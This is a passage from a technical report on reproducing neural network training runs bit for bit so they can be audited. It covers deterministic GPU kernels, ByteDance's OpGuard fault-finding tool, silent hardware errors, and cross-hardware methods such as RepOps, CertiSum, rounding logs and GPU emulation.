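A developer could allow for an unstable start by saving more checkpoints early. The Pythia models, whose training runs van der Wal and colleagues extended, already have checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps. Replays within the first few hundred steps are therefore short.

A late disturbance may still change some of a model's behavior. Networks with no barrier between them had different internal representations, and Kwok and colleagues note that such networks can perform differently on individual examples.

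In their fine-tuning experiments, pretrained networks were far less sensitive to disturbances than randomly initialized ones, but more pretraining did not always make them more stable. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining led to the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on math problems. In both models, disturbances early in fine-tuning did more damage than later ones. The first steps of a fine-tuning run may therefore need closely spaced checkpoints too, even if the base model was pretrained for a long time.

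The same experiments cast doubt on weight distance as a substitute for testing behavior. Larger distances generally went with larger barriers in ResNet-20, but distance and barrier size had little or no relationship in the fine-tuned language models.

### The length of the interval

A replay starts from the original run's state at a stored checkpoint, so it accumulates differences only from that point, whereas a complete rerun accumulates them from the first step. A replay from the checkpoint at step 41,000 to step 41,250 has only 250 steps in which to diverge. The final distance between two complete runs may therefore be a poor estimate of the error in such a replay.

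How the error grows within an interval depends on whether training amplifies it. If each step added an independent rounding difference of typical size d, and training neither enlarged nor reduced the earlier ones, the distance after n steps would be about d√n, or roughly 16d after 250 steps and 32d after 1,000. If training instead multiplied existing differences by a constant factor greater than one at each step, the error would grow exponentially, and a replay four times as long could be far less accurate.

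The evidence doesn't support a single growth rule. In Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiments, neither weight distance nor barriers grew exponentially, although a simplified mathematical model of training had led them to expect exponential growth. In Xin's mixture-of-experts models, tiny differences between the runs' predictions grew enormously within 64 steps. The experiments measured different things in different kinds of model. Kwok and colleagues also introduced only one disturbance, whereas an ordinary nondeterministic replay adds new ones at every step.

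None of these experiments measures how divergence in a large language model depends on both the length of the replayed interval and its position in pretraining. The Qwen runs come closest in size, but they started from a pretrained model and lasted only 200 steps. To measure this, a developer could take checkpoints from several stages of one pretraining run, replay 10, 100 and 1,000 steps from each with ordinary kernels, and compare the results with the original weights. Repeating each replay several times would show how much of the difference was noise, and testing all the models on one fixed setup would show how often that noise changed their answers.

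## Production reports of exact repetition on the original system

A developer that replays an interval on its own cluster needs only determinism, and several developers of large language models claim to have achieved it. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a debugging tool at ByteDance, says that Google built the training system for its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM so that resuming from any checkpoint gave bitwise identical results. The Chinese company Meituan trained LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, within 30 days on tens of thousands of accelerators. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says that the company made every computation and communication operation deterministic, and that rerunning any training step gave the same loss, bit for bit.

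Identical losses are good evidence of exact repetition, but they don't prove that the weights were identical. The model computes a step's loss before it updates the weights, so an error in the update can't affect the loss until a later step. Zhou and colleagues describe an example from a vision-language model that ByteDance trained on about a thousand GPUs. At step 3,080, a faulty kernel corrupted a few gradient values and, through them, a few weights. The loss at that step was the same as in a correct run, and at step 3,081 it differed by only 0.00001. A long series of identical losses makes a hidden difference less likely, but comparing hashes of the full training state would test for one directly.

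All of these reports come from the developers themselves. Most describe short stretches of training that engineers reran to find faults, since repeating a whole run would take about as much compute as the original.

### Why developers repeat steps

A sudden jump in the loss may come from unusual data, a software error or a failing chip. When correct computations repeat exactly, any difference between two passes through the same steps points to a fault. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two language models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives this as the reason for deterministic training. Deterministic training helps engineers debug hardware and software and trace a loss spike to its numerical cause.

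Exact repetition also lets engineers check new code. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes ten days of a production job on 1,000 GPUs, which breakdowns and manual changes split into 28 runs. After a manual restart, the engineers sometimes replayed the previous several steps with the new code to confirm that it produced the same loss curve bit for bit.

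Meituan used the same test for individual features. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), switching on certain fused kernels, which combine several operations into one, left the loss unchanged to the last bit. For features that couldn't meet that standard, the engineers traced the sources of the differences and compared the results with a reference implementation. They also got identical losses from two methods of sending tokens to experts on other GPUs by making both methods add numbers in the same order.

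### Deterministic kernels in DeepSeek-V4

The larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained both on at least 32 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* names three places in the backward pass where the order of operations could vary and describes a fix for each.

The first is attention, where a conventional kernel uses atomic additions to sum the processors' contributions to each key's gradient. DeepSeek gives each processor its own buffer and adds up the buffers in a fixed order. A GPU with a different number of processors might group the sum differently, so the method is deterministic on a given GPU but may not give bitwise identical results on another.

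In mixture-of-experts layers, GPUs send token data to the GPUs that hold the relevant experts, and several senders may write to one buffer at the same time. If the timing of these writes determines positions in the buffer, the tokens can end up in a different order on each run, which changes later sums. DeepSeek's software sets the token order on each GPU in advance and gives each sender a separate part of the buffer.

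The last is a matrix multiplication with only 24 output columns. DeepSeek still needs split-K here for very small batches, but it stores the partial sums separately and uses a second kernel to add them in a fixed order. Elsewhere, it mostly avoids split-K and replaces NVIDIA's matrix library with its own, so that a token's result doesn't depend on its position in the batch. This also helps training and inference results match.

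The system still depends on random draws, because it rounds the experts' gradients stochastically to 16 bits before GPUs exchange them.

*DeepSeek-V4* explains convincingly how its kernels remove known sources of variation. It describes their performance overhead as "minimal", but its account of the kernels gives no figure. The account also includes no test in which engineers repeated pretraining steps and compared the weights. It is harder to judge from this account how reliably the whole training system repeated itself over a long run.

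### The cost in speed

Meituan's deterministic kernel for the attention backward pass ran at 95% of the speed of the nondeterministic version. It ran at 1.6 times the speed of an earlier deterministic kernel, which must therefore have run at about 59%. For the operation that sums gradient contributions belonging to the same position, the default deterministic version added them one at a time and could be up to 50 times slower than the nondeterministic version. Meituan's engineers matched the nondeterministic version's speed by dividing the work among all the processors and combining the results in stages.

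These figures apply to single operations. If the attention backward pass took a fifth of a training step, running it at 95% speed would lengthen the step by only about 1%.

DASH, the method of Qiang and colleagues, tries to recover the time that processors lose while waiting to add their shares of the attention gradient in order. Suppose processors A to D each hold one block of keys, and each has to contribute to the gradients of query blocks 1 to 4. In FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, all four start with query block 1, finish at about the same time and then have to queue. DASH staggers them:

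| Processor | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At any moment, each processor works on a different query block, so none has to wait for another. The reduction order is still fixed, because block 1 always receives its shares from A, D, C and B in that order.

When tokens attend only to earlier ones, few queries use the keys near the end of a text, so those keys take less work. DASH balances the work by pairing long blocks with short ones. It also offers a simpler schedule that takes the query blocks in reverse order.

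On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, DASH ran the attention backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. For language models, the gain for a complete transformer block, including the forward pass, was 2% to 10%. Qiang and colleagues report an average gain of about 5% across all their models, which they say agrees with their experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

The schedule that was best in theory was not always the fastest. When every token attended to every other in sequences of 16,384 tokens, signals between processors took so long that the staggered schedule was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3. With larger attention heads, the paired schedule needed more of the GPU's fastest memory than was available, and the simpler reverse order performed better.

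DASH's gains are relative to a deterministic kernel that was already slow. In the worst case, that kernel loses 37.9% of throughput, and even the largest DASH speedup would bring it to only about 79% of the nondeterministic speed. Still, determinism on one system slows training much less than bitwise reproducibility across different hardware, which Donaghy and colleagues found made training take about five times as long as with optimized PyTorch.

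### Bitwise alignment at ByteDance

Zhou and colleagues use exact repetition to locate faults. Their tool, OpGuard, compares a suspect run with a reference run, which may use older code, different settings or another kernel. They define bitwise alignment as the longest initial stretch over which corresponding intermediate results in the two runs match bit for bit. Engineers use the first mismatch to decide where to look for the fault.

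The comparison works as follows:

1. Engineers start both runs from equivalent checkpoints, with the same data order and random seeds. They also fix the choice of library kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their sums.
2. A short trial identifies operations that both runs share, such as attention and normalization, even if they carry them out with different kernels.
3. During the main run, OpGuard records a small fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each of these operations. Saving the full values would make training about 3,000 times slower.
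4. OpGuard matches the two lists of fingerprints and finds the first difference, which it confirms by comparing the full values.

Engineers at ByteDance had applied OpGuard to 20 production faults by the time of the paper, on jobs with up to 512 accelerators. For 11 of them, they had reliable records of how long the diagnosis took by hand. Five of these cases bear directly on replay:

| Cause of the fault | By hand | With OpGuard |
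|---|---|---|
| A race between threads in the kernel for embedding gradients | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| A different network topology, which changed the order of sums across GPUs | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| A deterministic setting that was off | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| An overwritten optimizer step variable after a restart | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| A one-bit hardware error that sent a token to the wrong group of experts | 14 days | 30 minutes |

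The times for OpGuard are the engineers' rough estimates, but the causes are still informative. A replay starts by restarting from a checkpoint, and this company's engineers took three days to discover that a restart had restored the optimizer incorrectly.

The embedding fault that corrupted the vision-language model at step 3,080 came from a race in a PyTorch kernel that had contained the error for seven years. The result of a race depends on which thread finishes first, and in a later run the same fault occurred around step 1,535. A race like this can corrupt the original run but not occur in the replay, even if the data, seeds and settings are all correct. OpGuard deliberately leaves such timing differences alone because its purpose is to expose them.

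Zhou and colleagues found they could align runs more often than they had expected. Runs could match even when their code was several revisions apart or used different training frameworks, provided they performed the same calculation. This is encouraging for replay, but the engineers could usually rerun both sides of the comparison under controlled settings. An auditor may not be able to do that, and has to match a run that has already finished, with whatever settings it used.

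The researchers also tested the tool without its determinism controls, so it had to ignore small differences. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, it located 10 of the 20 faults exactly, and with 10⁻³ it located only 7. Some faults changed so few numbers that they were indistinguishable from rounding.

OpGuard's usual debugging mode makes training 25% to 45% slower, and its most thorough mode nearly doubles the training time, so engineers use them only when they suspect a fault. A lighter mode can run continuously with an overhead of about 1% or less, but it checks only communication between machines.

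### Changes during a long run

Even with deterministic kernels, a replay has to repeat every manual intervention, and large runs can have many. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual interruptions for code or data changes across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes on ByteDance's platform in three months. They also followed two pretraining jobs on 9,600 GPUs. A three-month job for a model with more than 70 billion parameters had 20 manual restarts, and a one-month job for a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion had 31.

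Many of these restarts brought in faster code. By the end, the two jobs used their GPUs 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficiently as at the start. The final version of the code may therefore round differently from earlier versions and be unable to replay an early interval exactly. ByteDance keeps every such code change in a database so that engineers can trace and reproduce it. An auditor would need to match each interval with the version of the code that ran it.

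Hardware failures add more restarts. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's experience with Llama 3, whose training on about 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on average. Over 54 days, that would come to roughly 470 failures. If a run continues on fewer GPUs after a failure, its layout changes, which may change its arithmetic. ByteDance keeps spare machines ready and replaces only those it removes, which makes it easier to retain the layout. Developers may still plan changes to the layout, for example by assigning more machines and dividing the work differently when a model moves on to longer texts late in pretraining.

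Engineers also intervene when training goes badly, by skipping a problematic batch or changing the learning rate. If they first return to an earlier checkpoint, the run passes through some step numbers twice. Suppose the loss spikes at step 41,600 and the engineers resume from step 41,000 with a lower learning rate. The run then has two different models at step 41,250, and only the second is an ancestor of the released model. An auditor who wants to know what the developer could have observed at the time may need the first. Because both have the same step number, the records have to show which pass each set of weights came from.

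### Silent hardware errors

A faulty chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In training on many machines, the GPUs combine their gradients at every step, so a corrupted value from one chip can enter the update for the whole model.

Standard checks miss many of the faulty machines. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of cases in ByteDance's production environment. OpGuard later identified 21 faulty machines that had passed the vendors' tests before training began, and engineers confirmed each fault with further stress tests.

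ByteDance also uses replay to find the faulty machine. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is producing errors. The engineers divide the machines into six groups of four neighbors and run a reduced version of the training job, with fewer layers, on each group. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails, they regroup the machines so that each new group contains every sixth machine. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 then fails, machine 13 is at fault, since only it was in both failing groups. This method relies on the error recurring in both rounds. Only 1.23% of failures in 19 large training jobs required it, because simpler measures resolved most of the others.

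Meituan checks for errors during training by recomputing some attention gradients and comparing the bits, which works only because the kernel is deterministic. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes another detector, which triggers a replay of the step before the optimizer updates the weights. In tests with injected errors, it caught 71% in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and 63% in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. It caught 78% to 86% of errors that affected 100,000 values, but only 41% to 43% of those that affected ten.

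If a detector catches an error before the update and the repeated step is correct, the error never enters the weights, and a later replay can match the original run. An undetected error can affect the weights, and a faithful replay on healthy hardware will not reproduce it. Zhou and colleagues encountered this when a failure in a production run on 1,024 machines did not recur in a replay on 512, because the faulty machine was not among the 512.

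If an undetected error occurs at step 41,100 of the original run, between the checkpoints stored at steps 41,000 and 42,000, the replay matches the original through step 41,099. It then computes step 41,100 correctly, so its weights differ from the original's from that step on, and at step 42,000 they don't match the stored checkpoint. With only the two checkpoints, the auditor can't tell whether the cause was a hardware error, a fault in the replay or a batch that the developer didn't declare.

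Hashes for every step would at least show that the mismatch began at step 41,100. The auditor could then repeat that step on several machines. If they all produced the same hash and it differed from the recorded one, a fault in a replay machine would be unlikely, but an undeclared change by the developer would remain possible. The auditor still could not recover the original weights for the rest of the interval unless someone had saved them or recorded the chip's exact errors. Replay of the next interval is unaffected because it starts from the stored checkpoint at step 42,000, which already contains the effects of the error.

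## Experiments in replaying on different hardware and software

The developers who repeated production steps did so on the cluster that had just run them. An auditor may attempt a replay five years later, when the developer has sold the GPUs and replaced the drivers and libraries several times. Chips, drivers, compilers and libraries change in ways that alter numerical results, and this version drift can stop a replay from matching even if the developer kept every record.

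Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example in FP16, another 16-bit format:

(65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) − (65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001)

The correct answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returned 0. The two large terms cancel, so the result depends on whether the small terms are lost before that happens. The same paper later finds that both chips' tensor cores add in the same way, and it doesn't explain why the results differed. Perhaps the software arranged the sum differently on the two GPUs, but an auditor would see a mismatch whatever the cause.

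Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same prompt on seven NVIDIA products and compared its hidden states, the intermediate values that pass between layers. The hidden states were identical on two versions of the A100, and also identical across two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. They differed among the A100, the H100 and the L40S. They also differed between the A100 and the A40, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so an auditor needs to know the exact model of GPU.

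Software updates had equally uneven effects. On an A100, moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, changed nothing, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the hidden states by 1% to 5%. Cankaya attributes the latter change to version 12.0 of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, which altered the available kernels and the rules for choosing among them.

Software makers promise repeatable results only under narrow conditions. PyTorch's promise covers only one release on one platform. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Intel's mathematics library repeats its results only if the program, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads all stay the same. Cankaya reports that NVIDIA's release notes document changes between toolkit versions in cuBLAS and in the accuracy of some mathematical functions. A driver update can also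 change the bits an unchanged program produces, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. This can happen if the program ships without finished machine code for the GPU, because the driver then generates that code when the program loads.

### One convention on every machine

RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, performs each operation the same way on every supported chip, even when a chip has a faster method. It fixes the reduction order, but Donaghy and colleagues explain that this alone isn't enough.

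Many chips can calculate a × b + c in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end. Others multiply, round, add and round again. For example, with three significant digits, a fused multiply-add calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 as 0.0001, because the exact product is 1.0201. The two-step calculation rounds the product to 1.02 first, so it gives 0. Compilers select the method automatically, and different compilers select different ones, but RepOps always uses the two-step calculation.

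Chips also differ in how they handle subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero (below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ in FP32) that a chip can store them only with reduced precision. CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep these numbers by default, while Apple GPUs replace them with zero. RepOps replaces them with zero on every chip because it can't make Apple GPUs keep them.

RepOps also computes each random number from the seed and a position, much like the method described earlier for dropout. The loss, the backward pass and the optimizer must be reproducible too, since a single operation that isn't would be enough to make the results differ.

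RepDL, another library, combines a fixed order of operations with correct rounding, which means that every operation returns the exact answer rounded once. This allows only one result, even for functions such as exponentials, which chips usually approximate in different ways. There is less evidence for RepDL than for RepOps. Rhyner and colleagues, in their comparison of earlier systems, class RepDL's reproducibility across hardware as partial or supported only by argument, and list no reported overhead.

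RepOps makes results match bit for bit but slows training, and the measured slowdown depends heavily on the comparison. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, tested an early version for NVIDIA GPUs. Multiplying matrices with more than about 1,000 rows and columns took less than 30% longer than with PyTorch's usual kernels, and training a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on an A100 took around 60% longer. Donaghy and colleagues later compared 16-bit RepOps with a well-optimized PyTorch program on eight H100s and found it 12 times slower. They trained Open-1B mostly with 8-bit integers, which reduced the gap. The later comparison is probably closer to the slowdown a large developer would see, because its baseline used PyTorch's compiler and fast attention kernels.

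Rhyner and colleagues point out that the fixed-order method in *Verde* assumes that every chip rounds each operation the same way. That isn't true of the low-precision matrix circuits that make modern GPUs fast. The method also doesn't cover sums across GPUs, which Open-1B's developers had to make reproducible separately. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so a future auditor would need either a preserved copy or a new implementation that follows the same conventions exactly.

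### Settling a dispute with one operation

Arun and colleagues built RepOps to support a way of settling disputes. A client gives the same training job to two companies. If the final weights differ, a referee with little computing power has to find out which company made the error. *Verde* does this as follows:

1. Each company supplies hashes of its training state at a number of evenly spaced steps, say 20.
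2. The referee finds the first interval where the companies agree on the starting hash but not on the final one.
3. Both companies rerun that interval and supply hashes at closer spacing. They repeat this until only one step remains.
4. Each company supplies hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalization.
5. The referee finds the first operation with matching inputs but different outputs, and computes it.

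With 20 hashes per round, each company reruns 1/20 of the job, then 1/400, and so on, for a total of about 5%. With 100 hashes it reruns about 1%, but has to store more checkpoints. Arun and colleagues estimate that storing the checkpointed weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred gigabytes with 20 hashes and a few terabytes with 100. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

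In an audit, the developer and the auditor could take the places of the two companies. If they disagreed about whose replay was wrong, a third party could settle the dispute without a cluster. The method identifies the correct result only if at least one side is honest. It also needs operations to be bitwise reproducible across all three parties' machines. Otherwise the third party could blame an honest side for a rounding difference.

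### Logged rounding decisions

A developer can also let GPUs round differently and record what the auditor needs to correct the differences. The method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* calculates in 64-bit precision (FP64) and rounds each layer's output to FP32, in both the forward and the backward pass. This rounding removes most small differences, but not those between values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

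Suppose the machines round to two decimal places. The developer's GPU gets 0.12499, which rounds to 0.12, while the auditor's gets 0.12501, which rounds to 0.13. If the developer has logged the rounding direction as "down", the auditor can correct the result to 0.12.

The auditor can't copy every rounding direction. Suppose the developer's GPU computes 0.12999 and the auditor's computes 0.13001. Both round to 0.13, but the developer's value was rounded up and the auditor's was rounded down. If the auditor copied "up", the result would become 0.14. The developer therefore logs a direction only for values near a rounding boundary and marks the rest "ignore". The threshold for logging a direction depends on how much results can differ between GPUs.

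The experiments used the ResNet-50 and GPT-2 models described earlier and three types of NVIDIA GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. With the logs, every pairing of GPU types produced identical models. Rounding alone did not stop the runs from diverging. The auditor needed about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50 and about 21 for GPT-2. With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

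The logs are large because they contain an entry for every layer output, although the auditor uses hardly any of them. After compression, the log for one step took 96 MB for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. ResNet-50's 23 million weights take up 92 MB in FP32, so storing them after every step would take about as much space as the log. Over the full run of 100 passes through the data, the log would come to roughly 7.5 terabytes.

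The log is smaller relative to the weights for GPT-2, whose weights take up nearly 500 MB, but its batches contained only 512 tokens. The log grows with the number of tokens in a batch, while the size of the weights stays the same. At the same rate per token, a batch of 4 million tokens would produce about 160 GB of log per step for this small model. For pretraining with large batches, the log would therefore take up far more space than the checkpoints it was supposed to replace. The method lets an auditor with different GPUs check the computation exactly, which stored weights can't do, but it saves storage only for small batches.

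A developer that still had the original GPUs could avoid storing most of the log. In these experiments, runs on the same type of GPU repeated exactly, so the developer could replay one interval on request and write the log for that interval only. This would no longer work once the developer no longer had those GPUs.

Rounding to fewer digits might make the log unnecessary. Reducing the rounding setting from 32 to 27 removed every mismatch in these tests without affecting accuracy, though it slowed training. Another model or GPU might still produce mismatches. The developer also has to set the logging threshold during training, so if a future chip differs from the original by more than the threshold allows, the log may lack a correction that the auditor needs. The paper leaves training across several GPUs to future work.

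The log gives a dishonest developer a little freedom to choose which model to release, because n borderline values allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of rounding directions. Every choice must still follow the declared data and settings, and according to the paper, it is unlikely that anyone could insert a chosen backdoor this way. The paper doesn't establish what else a developer could achieve by manipulating the log.

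### Exact sums on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs

CertiSum, a system by Rhyner and colleagues, needs neither a fixed order nor a log because its sums are exact. The difficulty is confirming, without repeating the work, that a particular sum meets the condition given earlier, which is that the absolute values of its products add up to less than 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million).

The proof that needs the least computation uses statistics that CertiSum collects while converting numbers to 4 bits. It multiplies the sum of the absolute values in one row by the largest absolute value in the other, and the true total can't be larger than this product. This takes the same small amount of work however long the rows are.

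The estimate can be much too high. For example, suppose two rows of 4,096 numbers are divided into blocks of 32, and every number has magnitude 4. One block in each row, at a different position in each, has a scale 256 times as large, so its numbers count as 1,024. Each row then totals 49,024, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives about 50 million, which is over the limit. CertiSum's other tests on whole rows fail too. But the two large blocks are never multiplied together, so applying the same calculation to each pair of corresponding blocks and adding the results gives only 326,656, which is well within the limit.

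If the block test also fails, CertiSum calculates the total of the absolute products more directly. If that fails, it recomputes the sum exactly by splitting it into shorter pieces, using FP64, or using large integers. When several GPUs share a sum, they keep their partial results exact and round only after combining them. For attention and most of the gradient calculations, the quick proof succeeds so rarely that CertiSum goes straight to the exact method.

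The 200-step comparison of AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 GPUs described earlier also included runs of Qwen3-8B-Base with CertiSum, on one and on four GPUs of each make. Their losses were identical at every step, on both web text and source code, and the hashes of their final weights and optimizer states matched. In the test that changed the layout every 40 steps, the CertiSum run matched a run that stayed on a single GPU.

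The tests did not change both the make of GPU and the way GPUs share the sums at the same time. The four-GPU layout used to compare AMD with NVIDIA did not split any sum between GPUs. The method should still work if an auditor changes both, but nobody has yet shown this in a training run.

The overhead of 12% to 61% given earlier applies to larger inputs. With smaller ones it was 15% to 77%. All the timings come from AMD GPUs. Training on source code took 16% to 22% longer per step than training on web text, mostly because CertiSum had more checking and exact calculation to do. With the larger inputs, CertiSum was still as fast as ordinary 16-bit training or up to 1.24 times faster. For a developer that already plans to train in 4 bits, exact replay on either make of GPU would therefore slow training moderately. The method is much less suited to 16-bit training, since numbers with more digits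 leave less room for exact sums. Rhyner and colleagues expect this problem even with an 8-bit format.

### Emulating an old chip

RepOps, rounding logs and CertiSum all require the developer to train in a special way. An auditor of an ordinary run could instead write software that imitates the old GPU's arithmetic on a new machine.

NVIDIA doesn't publish all the details of how its tensor cores add, so Badash and colleagues worked them out by experiment. To find out which products a chip adds together, they gave some of them large values that cancel and compared the result with one where those products were zero. If the results matched, the chip had added the large values together before anything else could interfere. To find out how many digits the chip keeps, they calculated

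1 − 1 + 2⁻ᶜ

with larger and larger values of c until the last term disappeared. Other tests showed which way the chip rounds and how it treats subnormal numbers.

The A100 adds eight products at a time in both FP16 and BF16, while the H100 adds sixteen and keeps one more bit. Both cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Badash and colleagues wrote a CPU program that follows these rules, and its results matched those of real GPUs on all 100,000 randomly generated multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices they tested.

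The program is slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds, depending on the number format and the GPU. A training step for a model with 1 billion parameters and a batch of 4 million tokens needs about as much arithmetic as 175,000 such multiplications, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That step would take one processor roughly 100 days. The code isn't optimized, and many processors could share the work, but replaying hundreds of steps this way would still take a very large amount of computation.

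*Hawkeye* covers only matrix multiplication. Cankaya emulated the entire forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. This required several further pieces:

- tables of the GPU's answers for functions such as exponentials, including one of 4 GB that covers every possible 32-bit input;
- the places where NVIDIA's compiler fuses a multiplication with an addition;
- the order in which the attention kernel works through a text;
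- a catalog of the kernels that cuBLAS selects for matrices of different sizes.

The emulator reproduced the full model's results on an A100 bit for bit with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. It also reproduced individual parts of the model on other GPUs and with inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. The main exception was the H100 with an input of 100 tokens, where cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that the emulator didn't cover, and 38% of the values in one matrix product were wrong.

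Cankaya estimates the computing power needed rather than measuring speeds. Checking a daily sample of 3,200 conversations with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would require about three server processors for the basic arithmetic. Emulating the GPU's order of addition would multiply that by at least ten. Even a tenfold increase assumes far faster emulation than *Hawkeye* achieved. *Hawkeye*'s timings work out to about 3 billion operations per second on the Apple processor, while Cankaya's estimate assumes more than a trillion on a server processor. Part of the gap comes from the hardware, but the emulators would also have to become much more efficient.

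Neither project emulated a training step, which would also require emulating the backward pass, the optimizer and, for a large model, the sums across GPUs. No emulator can recover the order of atomic additions from the code and data, so the original run has to use deterministic kernels.

### Keeping the old system

The simplest solution is to keep some of the old GPUs and a frozen image of the software. Since different cards of the same GPU model agreed in Cankaya's tests, an auditor could also rent a card of the right model. The match between the H100 and the H200 suggests that a later model can sometimes replace an earlier one, though the auditor would have to test this.

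These comparisons cover inference, and training adds further conditions. At ByteDance, a change in network topology altered the order of sums across GPUs. The auditor would have to rebuild the original layout, or use software that performs each GPU's share of the work in turn and combines the results in the original order. Open-1B's audit program does the latter, so one machine can replay a step that originally ran on 48 GPUs.

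A software image is usually a container, which holds the framework and its libraries but normally relies on the host machine's GPU driver. The developer should also keep a copy of the driver, and store compiled machine code for the GPU so that a newer driver doesn't have to generate it again.

If an old library no longer runs, someone may be able to rebuild its arithmetic. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* did this for cuBLAS by observing the library's behavior and writing new kernels to match. Apart from a bug found in cuBLAS, the new kernels returned the same bits in all tests on the H100, GB200 and GB300, at similar speed. The same work produced a program that can prove that two compiled kernels always give identical results, which an auditor could use to check a replacement kernel before relying on it. Both approaches require access to the old software, and rebuilt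 kernels still need a GPU that adds in the same way as the old one.

### Choices before and after training

The remedies differ most in how much a developer has to decide before training starts:

| Remedy | Before or during training | At the audit | Largest exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | Use its operations for the whole run | Replay on any supported processor | Open-1B, with 1.6 billion parameters |
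| Rounding logs | Use higher precision and log rounding directions | Replay on another GPU with the log | GPT-2, with 117 million parameters |
| CertiSum | Train in 4 bits with its operations | Replay on AMD or NVIDIA GPUs, in another layout if necessary | 200 steps of an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Emulation | Use deterministic kernels and record the full setup | Imitate the old GPU in software | Forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter model |
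| Preservation | Use deterministic kernels and save the software | Replay on the same GPU model | Inference on different cards of one model |

Emulation and preservation are the only ways to replay a run that has already finished in the ordinary way, and both fail if the run used nondeterministic kernels. Using deterministic kernels is therefore the most important choice for a developer that doesn't want the slowdown of bitwise reproducibility. These kernels slow training far less than RepOps does, and they keep an exact replay possible.

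Preservation is more practical for the first years because the replay runs at normal speed and needs no new software. Emulation could take over when working GPUs become scarce, but someone has to prepare for it while they still exist. Cankaya and Badash et al. both needed real chips to measure the arithmetic and check their programs. Before retiring a cluster, a developer could run the same measurements and save the intermediate results of a few complete training steps. Anyone who later builds an emulator could test it against those steps, including the backward pass and the sums across GPUs that today's emulators leave out.

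## Open-1B, a complete run built to be replayed

After training OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, its developers wanted more early checkpoints. According to *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, they loaded the original checkpoint from step 0 and trained again for 37,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Their training setup was nondeterministic, so the new checkpoints aren't identical to those of the original run.

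Gensyn designed Open-1B to avoid this problem. Donaghy and colleagues at the company presented the model in September 2026. It has 1.61 billion parameters, and they trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They released the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. To recover the weights from step 41,250, one can load the checkpoint from step 41,200 and replay only 50 steps.

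### One data stream for any number of GPUs

The training text comes from four public collections. Two contain web pages and supply 80% of the tokens, and the other two contain code and scientific or mathematical text. A random-number generator picks the collection that supplies the next document. Other generators shuffle the files in each collection and the documents in each file. All their seeds derive from the run's single seed, 42, and the shuffling seeds also depend on the collection's name. Gensyn hashed the names with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash function can turn the same name into a different number each time a program starts.

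The data loader joins the documents into one long sequence and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. The model reads 4,096 of them, and the extra token gives it something to predict after the last one. Each training step uses a fixed range of windows, which the program then divides among the GPUs. If there are R GPUs, window m goes to GPU number

m mod R

which is the remainder after dividing m by R. With 48 GPUs, window 1,000 goes to GPU 40. With 24 GPUs it goes to GPU 16, but the model still sees it at the second step.

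Donaghy and colleagues used no dropout, and they avoided stochastic rounding because it would have required another reproducible source of random numbers. Only the initial weights and the data order were random.

### Gradient sums in a fixed order

Changing the number of GPUs leaves the batches alone but still regroups the gradient sums. An exact replay therefore has to follow the original layout of six machines with eight GPUs each. For most of the run, a step contained 288 micro-batches of four windows, or six micro-batches per GPU. The cluster averaged their gradients in three stages:

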